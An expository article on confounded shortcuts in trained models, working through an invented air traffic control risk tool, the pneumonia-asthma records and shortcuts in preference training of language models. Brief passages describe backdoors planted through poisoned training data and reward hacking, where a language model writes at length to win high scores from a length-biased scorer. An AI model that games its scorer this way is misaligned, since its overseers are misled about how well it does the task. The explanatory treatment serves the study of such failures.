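# Confounded shortcuts in learned systems, and why their errors go unnoticed: an air traffic control example

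## Trained models and the air traffic controller's task

A trained model is a computer program whose behaviour comes from recorded examples rather than from rules written by a programmer. Its developers collect many past cases of a question, each with its recorded answer, and a fitting procedure adjusts the numbers inside the program until its outputs come close to those answers. The procedure keeps any pattern that reproduces the answers, regardless of why the pattern held. Some patterns held only because a third factor influenced both the question and the answer. A model that relies on such a pattern has learned a confounded shortcut. It answers well as long as the third factor behaves as it did in the records, but when that changes, it gives wrong answers that often still look plausible.

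Air traffic control is a good setting for studying the problem. Its basic safety rule comes down to two distances, so anyone can check whether an answer was right, and its archives hold millions of flights. But controllers routinely change what those flights do, so the archives show what happened with their intervention, which can differ a good deal from what would have happened without it.

### Fitting a model to examples

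Suppose an engineer wants a program that estimates how likely two aircraft are to come too close in the next ten minutes. She starts with an archive of past pairs. For each pair, it holds the *inputs*, which are the aircraft's positions, heights, speeds and headings. A *feature* is any property of the input that might be relevant to the answer, whether the engineer supplies it (the distance between the aircraft) or the model computes it (how fast that distance shrinks). The *label* is the recorded answer, 1 if the pair came too close and 0 if it did not.

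The model is a function $f_\theta(x)$ that turns an input $x$ into a probability. The symbol $\theta$ stands for its *weights*, the adjustable numbers inside it: a dozen in a simple formula, billions in a large neural network. Before training, the weights are arbitrary and so are the outputs. To improve them the engineer needs a *loss*, a number that measures how bad an output was. A common choice for yes-or-no questions is

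$$\ell(p,y)=\begin{cases}-\ln p & \text{if } y=1\\ -\ln(1-p) & \text{if } y=0\end{cases}$$

where $p$ is the model's probability and $y$ the label. If the two aircraft did come too close, an output of 0.9 costs 0.11, while an output of 0.1 costs 2.30, more than twenty times as much. Training means searching for the weights that make the average loss over all $n$ examples small:

$$L(\theta)=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\ell\big(f_\theta(x_i),y_i\big)$$

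For each weight, the computer works out whether a slight increase would raise or lower $L$. It then moves every weight a little in the direction that lowers $L$, and repeats both steps thousands or millions of times. Because nothing in the formula refers to causes, the model can learn to use any feature that lowers the average.

People use this method because it works. In *A Probabilistic Digital Twin of UK En Route Airspace*, Pepper, Keane and colleagues (2026) fitted a model of how aircraft climb and descend to records from NATS, the company that controls en-route traffic over the UK. On one week of traffic from July 2019, the model's predicted descent rates for Boeing 737-800s were off by an average of 566 feet per minute, compared with 1,009 for the industry's standard performance model. Pepper and colleagues credit the improvement to training on local data, which captures the procedures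 of a particular airspace and its airlines. Those patterns are real but local, so nobody should expect a model fitted over London to predict descents into Seoul equally well.

### What a held-out score supports

A low loss on the training examples is weak evidence that a model will do well on new ones, because a model with enough weights can memorise the training examples. Engineers therefore run a *held-out test*, which uses examples kept back from training but drawn from the same source. LORIA's *Estimating the risk with a test sample*, a textbook page from a French computer science laboratory, describes the usual method. Engineers divide the data at random into a training set and a test set, and leave the test set out of the whole training procedure, including the tuning of settings.

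*The Benchmarking Epistemology* (Freiesleben and Zezulka, 2025) distinguishes a model's *empirical error*, its average loss over the held-out set, from its *expected error*, the average loss it would have over unlimited further cases from the same distribution. Such a test can measure only the empirical error. It is a good estimate of the expected error if the held-out cases played no part in building the model, they are independent draws from one unchanging distribution, and there are enough of them.

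Getting enough test cases is easier than making sure they are independent. When a model answers 99% of 10,000 independent cases correctly, the standard error of that figure is $\sqrt{0.99\times0.01/10{,}000}$, about 0.1 percentage points, so a model with a true accuracy of 98% would be very unlikely to reach the same score by luck. But two radar snapshots of the same pair of aircraft, taken six seconds apart, are nearly the same case, and splitting snapshots at random can put one in the training set and the other in the test set. Splitting by whole flights or whole days avoids this.

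A perfect score on a held-out test doesn't measure how a model will perform on cases from another source, or from the same source after something there has changed. *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, from the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, reports that accuracy figures do not replicate from one dataset to another, even when the datasets are similar, although the ranking of models often does. The score is also an average, so a model that is right 99% of the time may make all its mistakes in one kind of encounter. And because only answers are scored, a model that is right for a bad reason scores as well as one that is right for a good reason.

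Human trainees face a stricter examination. At the NATS college they practise on about 30 simulator exercises and then sit an exam on exercises they have never seen. Carvell, Thomas and colleagues (2026), in *Human-in-the-Loop Testing of AI Agents for Air Traffic Control*, put AI agents through a version of the same course and kept the exam exercises hidden from them too. Unlike an ordinary held-out test, the exam also has an instructor who watches each thirty-minute run and writes a report on it, and a candidate with repeated flaws of technique can fail.

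### What an en-route controller does

En-route control covers the climb, cruise and descent between airports. Providers divide the airspace into *sectors*, blocks of sky that are each managed as a unit. A high-altitude sector can exceed 30,000 cubic miles, according to Scientific American's *Can AI Replace Air Traffic Controllers?* London's area control centre has 32 basic sectors and merges them to balance the workload. Pepper and colleagues write that between 5 and 15 combined sectors are usually open. One tactical controller normally runs each, often with a planning controller in support. Controllers in neighbouring sectors agree on the level and point at which they will hand over each flight.

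The controller's first duty is *separation*, keeping aircraft at least a set distance apart. *Section 5. Radar Separation*, part of the US Federal Aviation Administration's (FAA) rules for controllers, sets the lateral minimum on the FAA's main en-route system at 5 nautical miles (9.3 km) below 60,000 feet, or 3 in designated areas up to 23,000 feet. The vertical minimum, in the FAA's *Chapter 4. IFR*, is 1,000 feet up to 41,000 feet and 2,000 feet above that, but aircraft without approval for the tighter spacing need 2,000 feet from 29,000 feet upward. NATS teaches its trainees the same basic minimums, 5 nautical miles or 1,000 feet.

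Airservices Australia, the country's air traffic control provider, requires its controllers to keep aircraft apart either vertically or horizontally, but not necessarily both. Two jets may cross the same spot at the same moment if one is 1,000 feet higher. A *loss of separation* occurs only when the vertical and horizontal distances are both below their minimums at the same time.

A *conflict* is a loss of separation that lies ahead if nobody acts. Take two jets at flight level 350 (35,000 feet; flight levels count in hundreds of feet), each flying at 480 knots, which is 8 nautical miles a minute. Aircraft A flies east and is 40 miles short of the point where the paths cross. Aircraft B flies north and is 44 miles short of it. After $t$ minutes the distance between them is

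$$d(t)=\sqrt{(8t-40)^2+(8t-44)^2}$$

This is smallest at 5.25 minutes, when A is 2 miles past the crossing point and B is 2 miles short of it. They are then 2.8 miles apart at the same level, which is too close. The controller can change B's speed, heading or level. If B complies at once and there is no wind, the same geometry gives these results:

| Instruction to B | Closest lateral distance | Vertical distance | Separated? |
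|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.8 NM | 0 ft | No |
| Slow to 440 knots | 5.4 NM | 0 ft | Barely |
| Turn 10 degrees left | 8.0 NM | 0 ft | Yes |
| Descend to flight level 330 | 2.8 NM | 2,000 ft | Yes |

In practice the controller has far more options. Kent, De Ath and colleagues (2026), in *A Future Capabilities Agent for Tactical Air Traffic Control*, count roughly 70 headings for each aircraft, in steps of 5 degrees, and 20 flight levels between 20,000 and 40,000 feet. An instruction that separates one pair of aircraft can also put one of them in the path of a third. Controllers act on doubtful cases rather than waiting to see how they turn out. Carvell and colleagues explain that NATS teaches a fail-safe technique, in which the aircraft should stay separated even if the controller issues no further instruction.

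The FAA's *Pilot/Controller Glossary* (2026) defines instructions as directives that require a pilot to take a specific action, and gives "Turn left heading two five zero" as an example. An instruction that changes an aircraft's path is a *controller intervention*. If the controller turns B, the archive will show that the two aircraft passed 8.0 miles apart with no loss of separation, though they had been on course to pass 2.8 miles apart. NATS stores the instructions alongside the radar tracks, so an analyst can reconstruct what happened.

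Many datasets contain only tracks, which are records of aircraft positions over time. In *Learning to Explain Air Traffic Situation*, Chai, Yoon and Lee (2025) trained a model on four months of tracks around Incheon airport in South Korea. Controllers there often stretch or shorten the paths of arrivals from the west to keep them clear of other traffic. In one episode, a controller sent an aircraft on a direct route, which moved it ahead of another in the landing order. The tracks show the turn but not the controller's instruction. Chai and colleagues acknowledge that weather, airspace structure and flight procedures also shape such decisions, and that their model leaves out many of these factors.

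Software already helps controllers spot conflicts by projecting trajectories forward and comparing them, though the tools in service do not suggest what to do. More broadly, an *advisory tool* gives the controller a warning or a proposed instruction and leaves the decision to the controller. A learned tool could account for factors that the geometry above leaves out, such as differences in aircraft weight, shifting winds, and how quickly pilots respond. A model fitted to past flights can estimate what usually happened to pairs like A and B, but those outcomes also reflect the work of the controllers who were watching the aircraft.

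### Association and cause

Two quantities are *associated* when knowing one improves a guess about the other. One *causes* the other when changing the first would change the second. A model can reach a low loss by learning only associations, and often this does no harm.

An invented airport shows when it does. Fog leads the staff to turn the runway lights up, and fog also delays arrivals, because controllers space landings further apart in poor visibility. A *causal diagram* represents this with an arrow from each cause to each of its effects:

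bright runway lights ← fog → delayed arrivals

No arrow joins the lights to the delays. Fog is a *confounder*, a factor that influences both an input the model receives and the recorded outcome, so that the two are associated without one causing the other. Say the airport keeps records for 1,000 days, and arrivals run late on 80% of foggy days and 10% of clear ones, whatever the lights are doing:

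| | Lights bright | Lights dim |
|---|---|---|
| Foggy days | 180 days, 144 with delays | 20 days, 16 with delays |
| Clear days | 80 days, 8 with delays | 720 days, 72 with delays |
| All days | 260 days, 152 with delays (58%) | 740 days, 88 with delays (12%) |

A model that receives the light setting but not the weather will estimate a 58% chance of delay when the lights are bright and 12% when they are dim. These are the best estimates it can make from the light setting alone, given these records. If the airport then leaves the lights bright every day, the model will estimate 58% every morning, even though fog is as frequent as before and delays still occur on 24% of days.

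Ye, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *Spurious Correlations in Machine Learning*, name two ways in which variables can seem related when neither drives the other: coincidence, and confounding by an external variable. Collecting more records tends to remove a coincidental correlation, but not a confounded one. A million days of records from the same airport would yield the same 58% and 12%, estimated more precisely.

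Anyone who works at the airport would quickly spot the problem with the light switch. A flaw in a model of aircraft pairs is harder to spot, because the model combines many inputs at once and its warnings can look much like a competent colleague's. Its test data also come from the same archive as its training data, so the model can have an excellent test record and still be wrong in a way nobody notices.

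## What a confounded shortcut is and why training finds it

At the invented airport, anyone who already knows whether there is fog learns nothing more about delays from the runway lights. The lights help a model predict delays only if it has no record of the fog, and only while the staff keep turning them up in fog.

Tanaka, Tanaka and Hatanaka (2026), in *Shortcut Learning in Feature-Based Algorithm Selection*, give a definition that fits this case. They divide a model's input into a *core feature*, whose relation to the outcome still holds in use, and a *spurious feature*, which satisfies two conditions:

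$$z_{\text{spurious}}\not\perp y\mid z_{\text{core}}\ \text{ in training},\qquad z_{\text{spurious}}\perp y\mid z_{\text{core}}\ \text{ in use}$$

Here $y$ is the label, $\perp$ means "is independent of" and the bar means "given". In the training data, the spurious feature helps to predict the label even when the core feature is known, but in use it adds no further information. A model that relies on the spurious feature has learned a *shortcut*, and the shortcut is confounded if a confounder produced the correlation between that feature and the label.

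A model that receives only the light setting has no core feature. The lights satisfy the first condition in the old records, and the second as soon as the staff leave them on every day. If the inputs also include the weather, the first condition fails because the lights no longer add any information. A confounder therefore does most of its damage when it is missing from the inputs or measured badly.

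Tanaka and colleagues measured a shortcut of this kind in models that predict which of two optimisation algorithms will do better on a given problem. Both algorithms only check which of two candidate solutions scores higher, so stretching the scale of the scores doesn't change how they search. On ordinary test problems, the predictions accounted for 85% of the variation in the results. After the researchers stretched the scale, that fell to 23%, although the right answers hadn't changed. A model that used only features unaffected by the stretching accounted for 45% on both sets of problems. Much of the original 85% must have come from information that makes no difference to the algorithms.

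The definition is too narrow if read literally. If the staff began turning the lights up only on clear days, the lights would still carry information about delays, but the correlation would be reversed. The second condition would then fail, even though a model that kept the old rule would do worse than ever. Tanaka and colleagues themselves illustrate shortcut learning with a cue whose correlation reverses. It makes more sense to treat the two conditions as the clearest case, and to call a correlation spurious whenever it held in the training data and doesn't hold in use.

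### Where the correlation comes from

Fog is a *common cause*, since it affects both the lights and the delays. Common causes also link many of the objects in photographs. Nautilus' *Is Artificial Intelligence Permanently Inscrutable?* describes a network that answers questions about pictures of rooms. When researchers asked it whether a window had drapes, it looked at the bottom of the picture first and stopped looking if it found a bed. People tend to furnish bedrooms with both a bed and drapes, so the bed was a good clue in the pictures the network had learned from, though it would be a poor one in a furniture warehouse.

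The way cases are selected for the archive can also create a correlation between two unrelated properties. Suppose an airline operates 1,000 flights. An engine warning comes on during 100 of them and the radio fails on 100. The two faults are unrelated, so 10 flights have both. The crew files a report only if something went wrong, which makes 190 reports. Of the 100 reports with a radio failure, 10 also mention an engine warning. All 90 reports without a radio failure mention one, because otherwise the crew would have had nothing to report. A model trained on the reports will predict an engine warning whenever the radio works, even though the chance of a warning over all 1,000 flights is 10% whether the radio works or not.

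The third origin is a *past action* that changed the outcome before anyone recorded it. It matters most for air traffic control, because controllers turn aircraft away from each other all day, but the best-known case comes from medicine.

*Intelligible Models for HealthCare*, by Caruana, Lou and colleagues, describes a large American project from the mid-1990s that tested whether machine learning could predict which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could admit those at high risk and treat the others as outpatients. Neural networks gave the most accurate predictions. A less accurate method, which produced readable rules, learned that a history of asthma lowers a patient's risk of dying from pneumonia. This rule described the records correctly, even though doctors consider asthma a serious danger for such patients. Patients with asthma who arrived with pneumonia usually went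 straight to intensive care, and the treatment worked so well that they died less often than other patients.

Suppose 20% of pneumonia patients with asthma would die on ordinary care and 5% die in intensive care, while the average for all patients is 11%. The records show only the 5% rate, because these patients received intensive care. A model trained on those records would therefore rate them as safer than average. A hospital that used the model to choose whom to send home would start with the patients rated safest, and those with asthma would lose the intensive care that had lowered their risk.

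Intensive care isn't strictly a confounder here, because it affects who survives but not who has asthma. It becomes a confounder if it also changes an input to the model, such as the result of a blood test taken after treatment began. In both cases, the records mix the effect of the patient's condition with the effect of what people did about it, and the model can't separate them.

The explanation rests on the doctors' judgement. In *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, Caruana recounts that the doctors at the project meeting thought about the rule and said that it was probably a true pattern, and that most of these patients had probably gone straight into hospital. In a set of slides, Caruana (2017) adds that people with asthma often seek care sooner. They could continue to do so under a new admission policy, and then part of the association would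 last and only the rest would be spurious. An experiment could separate the two parts, but Caruana and colleagues point out that changing or randomising patients' care to get better data is usually unethical.

The project team decided against the neural networks. They inferred that the networks must have learned the asthma pattern because the rule-based method had, but nobody could read the networks to check. The team worried more about similar patterns that the rules had not revealed. Pregnant women, for example, might also have received aggressive treatment and so look safe to send home. The team chose logistic regression, a simple weighted sum of the features. It had also learned that asthma lowers risk, but a person could see the weight on asthma and change it.

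Two decades later, Caruana and colleagues fitted a readable but more accurate model to 14,199 patients from the project, and the asthma pattern appeared again. The new model also predicted lower risk for patients with chronic lung disease or a history of chest pain, and the researchers suspect that early or aggressive care explains these results too. It also predicted lower risk for patients with no recorded result for blood urea nitrogen, a routine measure of kidney function. Doctors seem to skip that test when a patient looks healthy. If so, the patient's general health affects both whether the result is missing and whether the patient survives, so one hospital dataset can contain shortcuts with different origins.

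### Spurious for what purpose?

Caruana (2022), in *Friends Don't Let Friends Deploy Black Box Models*, calls the pneumonia model good for health insurers but says it needs repair before anyone uses it to decide on treatment. An insurer wants to know how many patients will die under the care hospitals already give, and the asthma pattern is correct and useful for that. A hospital deciding whether to give that care needs to know what would happen without it. The weights and the data are the same in both cases, so the fault can't lie in the correlation alone.

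Statisticians call a correlation spurious whenever it comes from coincidence or confounding, regardless of what it is used for. In *The Pragmatic Frames of Spurious Correlations in Machine Learning*, Bell and Wang (2024) use an example about the moon to show why this definition is little help to someone building a predictor. The phase of the moon affects both the height of the tides and the brightness of the night. Making the night brighter wouldn't raise the tide, so the correlation between brightness and tides is spurious in the statistical sense. But the correlation is also stable, and a model could use it to predict tides fairly well.

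Bell and Wang reviewed 65 works and found that machine learning researchers often use other standards. Some object to a correlation because it is irrelevant to the task, others because it fails on new data, because a human wouldn't use it, or because it does social or ethical harm. These standards can conflict. For example, moonlight generalises well as a clue to the tides, but few people would use it when they could consult a tide table. The human standard is the least convincing of the four, because one reason to train a model is to find regularities that people have missed. In *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020) accept that what counts as the intended rule is "in the eye of the beholder", and note that people may want a model to improve on human performance in medicine and other safety-critical work.

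Tanaka and colleagues define a spurious correlation by comparing two settings, training and use. People choose the use, but once they have chosen it, whether a feature still helps to predict the outcome there is a question of fact. Nobody has records from the future, so calling a correlation spurious before a model goes into service is a prediction about what will change. That prediction was easy for the pneumonia model, because the hospital planned to change patients' care on the model's advice, and that care had produced the pattern.

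### Shortcuts and other kinds of failure

*Overfitting* means learning details of the training data that don't recur in new data from the same source. Geirhos and colleagues distinguish this from learning a shortcut. An overfitted rule does well on the training data but badly on a held-out test, whereas a shortcut does well on both and fails only when the data change in a systematic way. A model that memorises a single mislabelled radar plot is overfitting. Relying on the runway lights is not overfitting, because they predict delays on every new day as long as the airport runs as before.

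Computer scientists have long illustrated shortcuts with a story that often confuses them with overfitting. An army trains a neural network to find tanks in photographs. The network classifies every photograph correctly, even those held back from training, but then fails in the field because every photograph with a tank was taken on a cloudy day and every photograph without one on a sunny day. *The Neural Net Tank Urban Legend*, a web essay that collects versions of the story going back to the early 1990s, finds no original source for it. The versions differ in the decade, the country, the weather and whether the tanks were real or plywood. In some of them, the network already fails on the held-back photographs, which would make it a case of overfitting.

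The disaster in the story probably never happened. The essay traces the story to a question from the computer scientist Edward Fredkin. He recalled in 2013 that about fifty years earlier he had heard a talk on a network that found tanks in pictures, and had stood up to suggest that it was only telling bright pictures from dim ones. He didn't claim that anyone had checked. Laveen Kanal and N. C. Randall did publish on a tank-recognition project in 1964, and Kanal later wrote that it worked well enough for the US Army to classify the final reports. An earlier report from the same project describes a processing step that removes absolute brightness from the photographs.

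Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of artificial intelligence, told a similar but better-sourced story in 2011. A friend in Italy had trained an early neural network to tell chorales by Bach from chorales by conservatory students. Minsky looked through the scores and noticed that the notes in one corner of the page were enough to separate the two sets. He recalled that his friend went back to the data and confirmed it. The account relies on Minsky's memory, but he was present for the events he described.

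*Random error* is easier to distinguish from a shortcut. Measurement noise pushes answers in both directions, so the errors tend to cancel over many cases. A shortcut's errors all go in the same direction and recur whenever the spurious feature is misleading.

A *backdoor* is a misleading cue that someone plants on purpose. For example, an attacker might add training examples in which a small mark always appears with a label the attacker has chosen, and the model learns to use the mark as it would any other useful feature. The mark doesn't occur in ordinary data, so the backdoor has no effect until the attacker uses it. A shortcut can arise without an attacker, and it can influence every answer the model gives.

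*Reward hacking* occurs when a system under training raises its score without getting better at the task the score was meant to measure. Sometimes a shortcut causes this. For example, many developers train language models with a second model that scores answers. If this scorer has learned to rate long answers highly, the language model will get high scores by writing at length. *Rectifying Shortcut Behaviors in Preference-based Reward Learning* treats this whole class of reward hacking as shortcut behaviour. But a system can also exploit a bad scoring rule that a programmer wrote by hand, even though no model has learned anything spurious.

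*Goal misgeneralisation* is the corresponding failure in a system that acts. During training, the system learns to pursue something correlated with the intended goal, and it continues to pursue it, perhaps very competently, when the two are no longer correlated. The result can be a long series of well-executed wrong actions, rather than the single wrong answer that a shortcut produces in a classifier.

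### A calculation with two cues

A small example shows why even a learner that makes perfect use of its data will take a shortcut. Suppose a model receives two yes-or-no cues for each case. The core cue matches the label in 90% of training cases, and the shortcut cue matches it in 98%. Half the labels are yes and half are no, and the cues' errors are independent given the label. The table shows how 1,000 cases divide in training, and how they divide in use if the shortcut cue becomes random while the core cue stays 90% accurate.

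| Which cues match the label | Training | Use |
|---|---|---|
| Both | 882 | 450 |
| Only the shortcut cue | 98 | 50 |
| Only the core cue | 18 | 450 |
| Neither | 2 | 50 |

The best way to combine independent cues is to add up their *log-odds*. The odds of yes are its probability divided by the probability of no, and the log-odds are the natural logarithm of that ratio. Write $c$ for the core cue and $s$ for the shortcut cue, each equal to $+1$ for yes and $-1$ for no. Then

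$$\ln\frac{P(\text{yes})}{P(\text{no})}=c\,\ln\frac{0.90}{0.10}+s\,\ln\frac{0.98}{0.02}=2.20\,c+3.89\,s$$

No other use of the two cues gives a lower average loss on the training data. If both cues point to yes, the sum is 6.09, which gives a probability of 99.8%. If the core cue points to yes and the shortcut cue to no, the sum is −1.69, and the probability of yes is 16%. Because the shortcut cue has the larger weight, the model always gives the answer that cue points to, and the core cue affects only how confident the model is.

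Relying on the shortcut cue works very well in training. The cues disagree in 116 of the 1,000 cases, and the shortcut cue is right in 98 of those. The model scores 98%, while the core cue alone would score 90%, and a held-out test from the same source would give the same figures. The model fits its data correctly, and forcing it to ignore the shortcut cue would add 80 errors per thousand cases.

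Once the shortcut cue is random, the model scores 50%, while the core cue alone would still score 90%. The cues now disagree in half of all cases, and the model gets only 10% of those right. When they agree, it assigns its answer a probability of 99.8% but is right 90% of the time. Its average loss rises from 0.06 to 1.15, which is worse than the 0.69 it would get by answering 50% to every question.

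Shortcut cues that are less reliable than the core cue can still do harm in combination, and real inputs can contain hundreds of them. A cue that matches the label in 80% of cases has a weight of 1.39, too little to outweigh the core cue's 2.20. Two independent cues of that quality have a combined weight of 2.77, so the model will follow them whenever both point against the core cue.

### What pushes training further towards shortcuts

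So far the shortcut has won because it, or several cues together, predicted better than the core feature. Real training weighs cues less evenly than the calculation did, and it can favour a shortcut that predicts no better. One cause is *simplicity bias*, the tendency of training to settle on features that are easy to compute from the input. A network can compute the brightness of a photograph, which is an average over its pixels, with a single weighted sum. Recognising the outline of a tank takes many steps, and the network has to learn all of them during training. *Spurious Correlation Learning in Preference Optimization* (Moya, Semendinger and colleagues, 2026) summarises earlier work in which gradient descent, the step-by-step adjustment of weights, fits the easier features first.

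Fitting the shortcut cues first slows down the learning of everything else. With the loss for yes-or-no questions, each training example pushes on the weights in proportion to $1-p$, where $p$ is the probability the model currently gives to the correct label. An example that the model gets right with 98% confidence pushes with a strength of 0.02, compared with 0.5 at the start of training. In the two-cue example, suppose the model has already found the weight of 3.89 for the shortcut cue and still has a weight of zero for the core cue. The average push on the core weight is then 0.03, about a thirteenth of its starting value of 0.40. Researchers call this *gradient starvation*. The core weight still grows, but slowly, and it will be too small if the engineer stops training early.

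Animals show something similar. Geirhos and colleagues mention the blocking effect, in which an animal that has learned to expect food after a flash of light sometimes fails to learn a second signal that predicts the food equally well.

If the shortcut matches the label in every training case, even unlimited training may not help, because the core feature never gives a better answer than the shortcut. In a small experiment of this kind, Geirhos and colleagues trained a three-layer network to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training pictures, stars appeared only at the top right or bottom left, and moons only at the top left or bottom right. The network did well on new pictures with the same arrangement. When the researchers moved the shapes to other positions, its accuracy fell to that of random guessing, so it had learned the shapes' positions but nothing useful about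 their appearance.

A network could have solved the training pictures using at least three rules: shape, position, or the number of white pixels, since the moons were smaller than the stars. A person would naturally choose shape, but nothing in the pictures shows that shape is the intended rule. Bell and Wang note that, more generally, infinitely many functions fit any given set of examples perfectly, and developers have only limited control over which one the fitting procedure finds. The design of the network has some influence. Geirhos and colleagues note that a convolutional network, which applies the same small filters everywhere in a picture, couldn't have taken the position shortcut.

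Recent experiments on language models use a score called *feature strength* to predict which of two features a model will adopt when both fit the labels equally well. For example, an engineer trains a model to separate computer code in which everything is in Spanish from ordinary prose in English. She then tests it on English code and Spanish prose, where the two features give opposite answers. In this case the model sorts by language, even if the engineer wanted it to recognise code. Each feature's score is calculated from many such tests, much as a chess player's rating is calculated from many games, and the difference between two scores predicts which feature a model will adopt.

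The ratings are fairly stable across language models, though they depend on the training method. Features that show in every line of a text, such as its language or being written in all capitals, tend to be strong. Lying and flattery tend to be weak, at least in small models. A developer who trains a lie detector on lies that happen to share a style may therefore get a style detector. The experiments use short artificial passages in which the two features coincide perfectly. This seldom happens in real data, so the ranking is a better guide to which shortcuts to suspect than to how often they occur.

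### Shortcuts in the later training of language models

Developers train a language model to predict text, then to give answers that people like. In the second stage, called *post-training*, people or other models compare two answers to the same request and pick the better one. A common method, direct preference optimisation, adjusts the model to favour the chosen answers over the rejected ones. Chosen answers often share traits besides quality. For example, they may be longer, more polite or more likely to agree with the user.

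Moya and colleagues prove, for a simplified model, that this kind of training puts weight on such features even with unlimited data. In their model the score of an answer is a weighted sum of its features. Let $\Delta\phi$ be the chosen answer's features minus the rejected answer's, and let $\tilde\theta$ be the change in the weights since the start of this training. The loss for one comparison is

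$$-\ln\frac{1}{1+e^{-\beta\,\tilde\theta\cdot\Delta\phi}}$$

where $\beta$ is a setting that controls how closely the model stays to its starting point. This is the yes-or-no loss again, applied to a difference between two answers. At the start of training, each weight moves in proportion to the average difference $\mu$ in its feature. If the chosen answers are longer on average, the weight on length goes up at the very first step. For small changes in the weights, training comes to rest where

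$$\Sigma\,\tilde\theta=\frac{2}{\beta}\,\mu$$

Here $\Sigma$ is a table of averages that records how strongly the feature differences vary together. This equation can give a spurious feature weight because its average difference isn't zero, as with length, or because it varies together with a feature that does matter, so that some of the weight that should go to quality goes to the spurious feature instead. The two effects could cancel exactly, but only by coincidence. As with the airport's records, more data from the same source only makes the estimates of $\mu$ and $\Sigma$ more precise.

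The proof assumes a fixed set of features and small changes in their weights, and neither assumption is strictly true of a large language model. Moya and colleagues therefore also trained small neural networks on comparisons and tested them on data in which the spurious correlations were reversed. Accuracy was about 25% with both 2,000 and 128,000 training comparisons.

The researchers also trained Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, a small language model from Meta, to recommend one of two hotels. Price, distance, star rating and amenities determined the better choice, but irrelevant details such as the street number and lobby size had a 0.99 correlation with it in training. The model chose correctly 92% of the time on new examples with the same correlation. Its accuracy was 74% without the correlation and 64% with the correlation reversed. It can't have relied on the irrelevant details alone, or its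 accuracy with the correlation reversed would have been far below 50%. The researchers built in an extremely strong correlation, so the experiment provides little evidence about how large the effect is in commercial systems.

Training data can acquire such correlations when people try to save work. One easy way to produce comparisons without a judge is to take every chosen answer from one model and every rejected answer from a weaker one. But then any stylistic difference between the two models also separates chosen from rejected answers. *Exploring the Limits of the Delta Learning Hypothesis* (2026) argues that spurious features are more likely to emerge from data made by a few pairs of models than from data made by a large and varied pool. In its experiments, the training statistics for single-pair data differed substantially from those for data from a pool of models with an outside judge.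 The paper attributes the gap to additional signals in the single-pair data and to reward hacking based on them. This explanation is inferred from the course of training, since the statistics don't show what the signals are.

If the problem comes from the data, different data should reduce it. Moya and colleagues added *ties*, pairs of equally good answers that differ in their spurious features, and randomly labelled one of each pair as better. A model that favours longer answers will be wrong on about half of the ties, and the loss penalises its confident errors more than it rewards its confident successes, so training lowers the weight on length. In the hotel test, adding ties equal to 30% of the training data raised accuracy under the reversed correlation from 64% to 87%, while accuracy on ordinary examples stayed at 92%. For developers who can train on only some of the ties, *Selective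 Tie Learning* (2026) selects those that most affect the model's reliance on spurious features. Ties can work without anyone naming the spurious features, but the tied answers have to differ in them, and someone has to judge correctly that the answers are equally good.

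## The air traffic control example

In the pneumonia records, asthma looked less dangerous than it was because patients with asthma received intensive care. A piece of airspace can also look safer in traffic records than it is, because controllers work hardest where the risk is greatest. The example below concerns a tool that learns from recorded traffic to score the risk that two converging aircraft will lose separation. The airspace, the tool and the rates are invented, and the rates are far above real ones to keep the numbers easy to follow.

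### Ten thousand pairs

Suppose an archive holds 10,000 pairs of converging aircraft. 1,000 pairs met where two busy routes cross, and 20% of them would have lost separation if no controller had acted. The other 9,000 met elsewhere, and 2% of them would have. The controllers knew the crossing's reputation, so they gave instructions to separate 99.5% of the pairs there, compared with 50% elsewhere, and every instruction worked. They couldn't tell in advance which pairs at a given place would lose separation, so they were equally likely to intervene with dangerous and harmless pairs there.

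| | Crossing | Elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| Pairs | 1,000 | 9,000 |
| Losses of separation if nobody had acted | 200 (20%) | 180 (2%) |
| Share of pairs that controllers separated | 99.5% | 50% |
| Losses of separation in the archive | 1 (0.1%) | 90 (1%) |

The place that is ten times more dangerous looks ten times safer. If $r$ is the share of pairs that would lose separation without help, and $a$ is the share that controllers separate, the recorded rate is

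$$r_{\text{recorded}}=r\,(1-a)$$

which gives 0.20 × 0.005 = 0.001 at the crossing and 0.02 × 0.50 = 0.01 elsewhere. The reversal needs a very high $a$ at the crossing. If controllers had separated 90% of the pairs there, the recorded rate would have been 2%, still twice the rate elsewhere, though far short of the true factor of ten. At 95% the two places would look equally safe, and only above that does the order flip.

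The engineer trains the tool on each pair's positions, heights, speeds and headings ten minutes before the aircraft were closest, with a label for whether they lost separation. The inputs don't include the controllers' instructions or a marker for the crossing, but the tool can identify pairs at the crossing from their positions. Suppose for simplicity that nothing else in the inputs helps to predict the label. The average loss is then lowest when the tool gives each pair the recorded rate as its score, which is 0.1% for any pair at the crossing and 1% for any other pair.

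Training pushes the tool strongly away from the right answer. If one pair in 1,000 at the crossing loses separation, scoring every pair 0.1% gives an average yes-or-no loss of 0.008. Scoring every pair 20%, the true risk without a controller, gives an average loss of 0.22, about 28 times as much.

As with intensive care, the controller's intervention becomes a confounder only if it also changes one of the tool's inputs. That happens if the tool learns from later snapshots as well, because an aircraft that a controller turned two minutes ago has a new heading. The tool could learn that aircraft on that heading near the crossing are safe, which was true of the ones a controller had turned onto it. An aircraft on the same heading for another reason may not be safe, because no controller has turned it away from a conflict.

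### After the tool goes into service

The controllers get the tool as an advisory display that ranks pairs of aircraft by risk, and they come to focus on the pairs it ranks highest. At the crossing, they now separate only 50% of the pairs. Of the next 1,000 pairs there, 100 lose separation, although the tool predicted only one.

The extra attention elsewhere does not make up for the added losses at the crossing. Counting one intervention for each pair separated, the controllers used to make 995 at the crossing and 4,500 elsewhere. They now make 500 at the crossing, which frees 495. If they use all of those elsewhere, they separate 4,995 of the 9,000 pairs there, and losses there fall from 90 to 80. Total losses still rise from 91 to 180, for the same number of interventions. Each intervention they move away from the crossing allows 0.2 losses there on average and prevents 0.02 elsewhere.

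The score of 0.1% accurately predicted what would happen at the crossing as long as controllers kept working there as before, but they took it as a reason to stop doing so.

Retraining the tool doesn't solve the problem. If the engineer uses only the new traffic, the crossing has a recorded rate of 10% and goes to the top of the list. Controllers turn their attention back to it, the losses disappear from the records, and after the next retraining the crossing looks safe again. If she pools the old and new records, the crossing has 101 losses in 2,000 pairs, for a score of 5%. That is much better than 0.1%, but still a quarter of the true risk.

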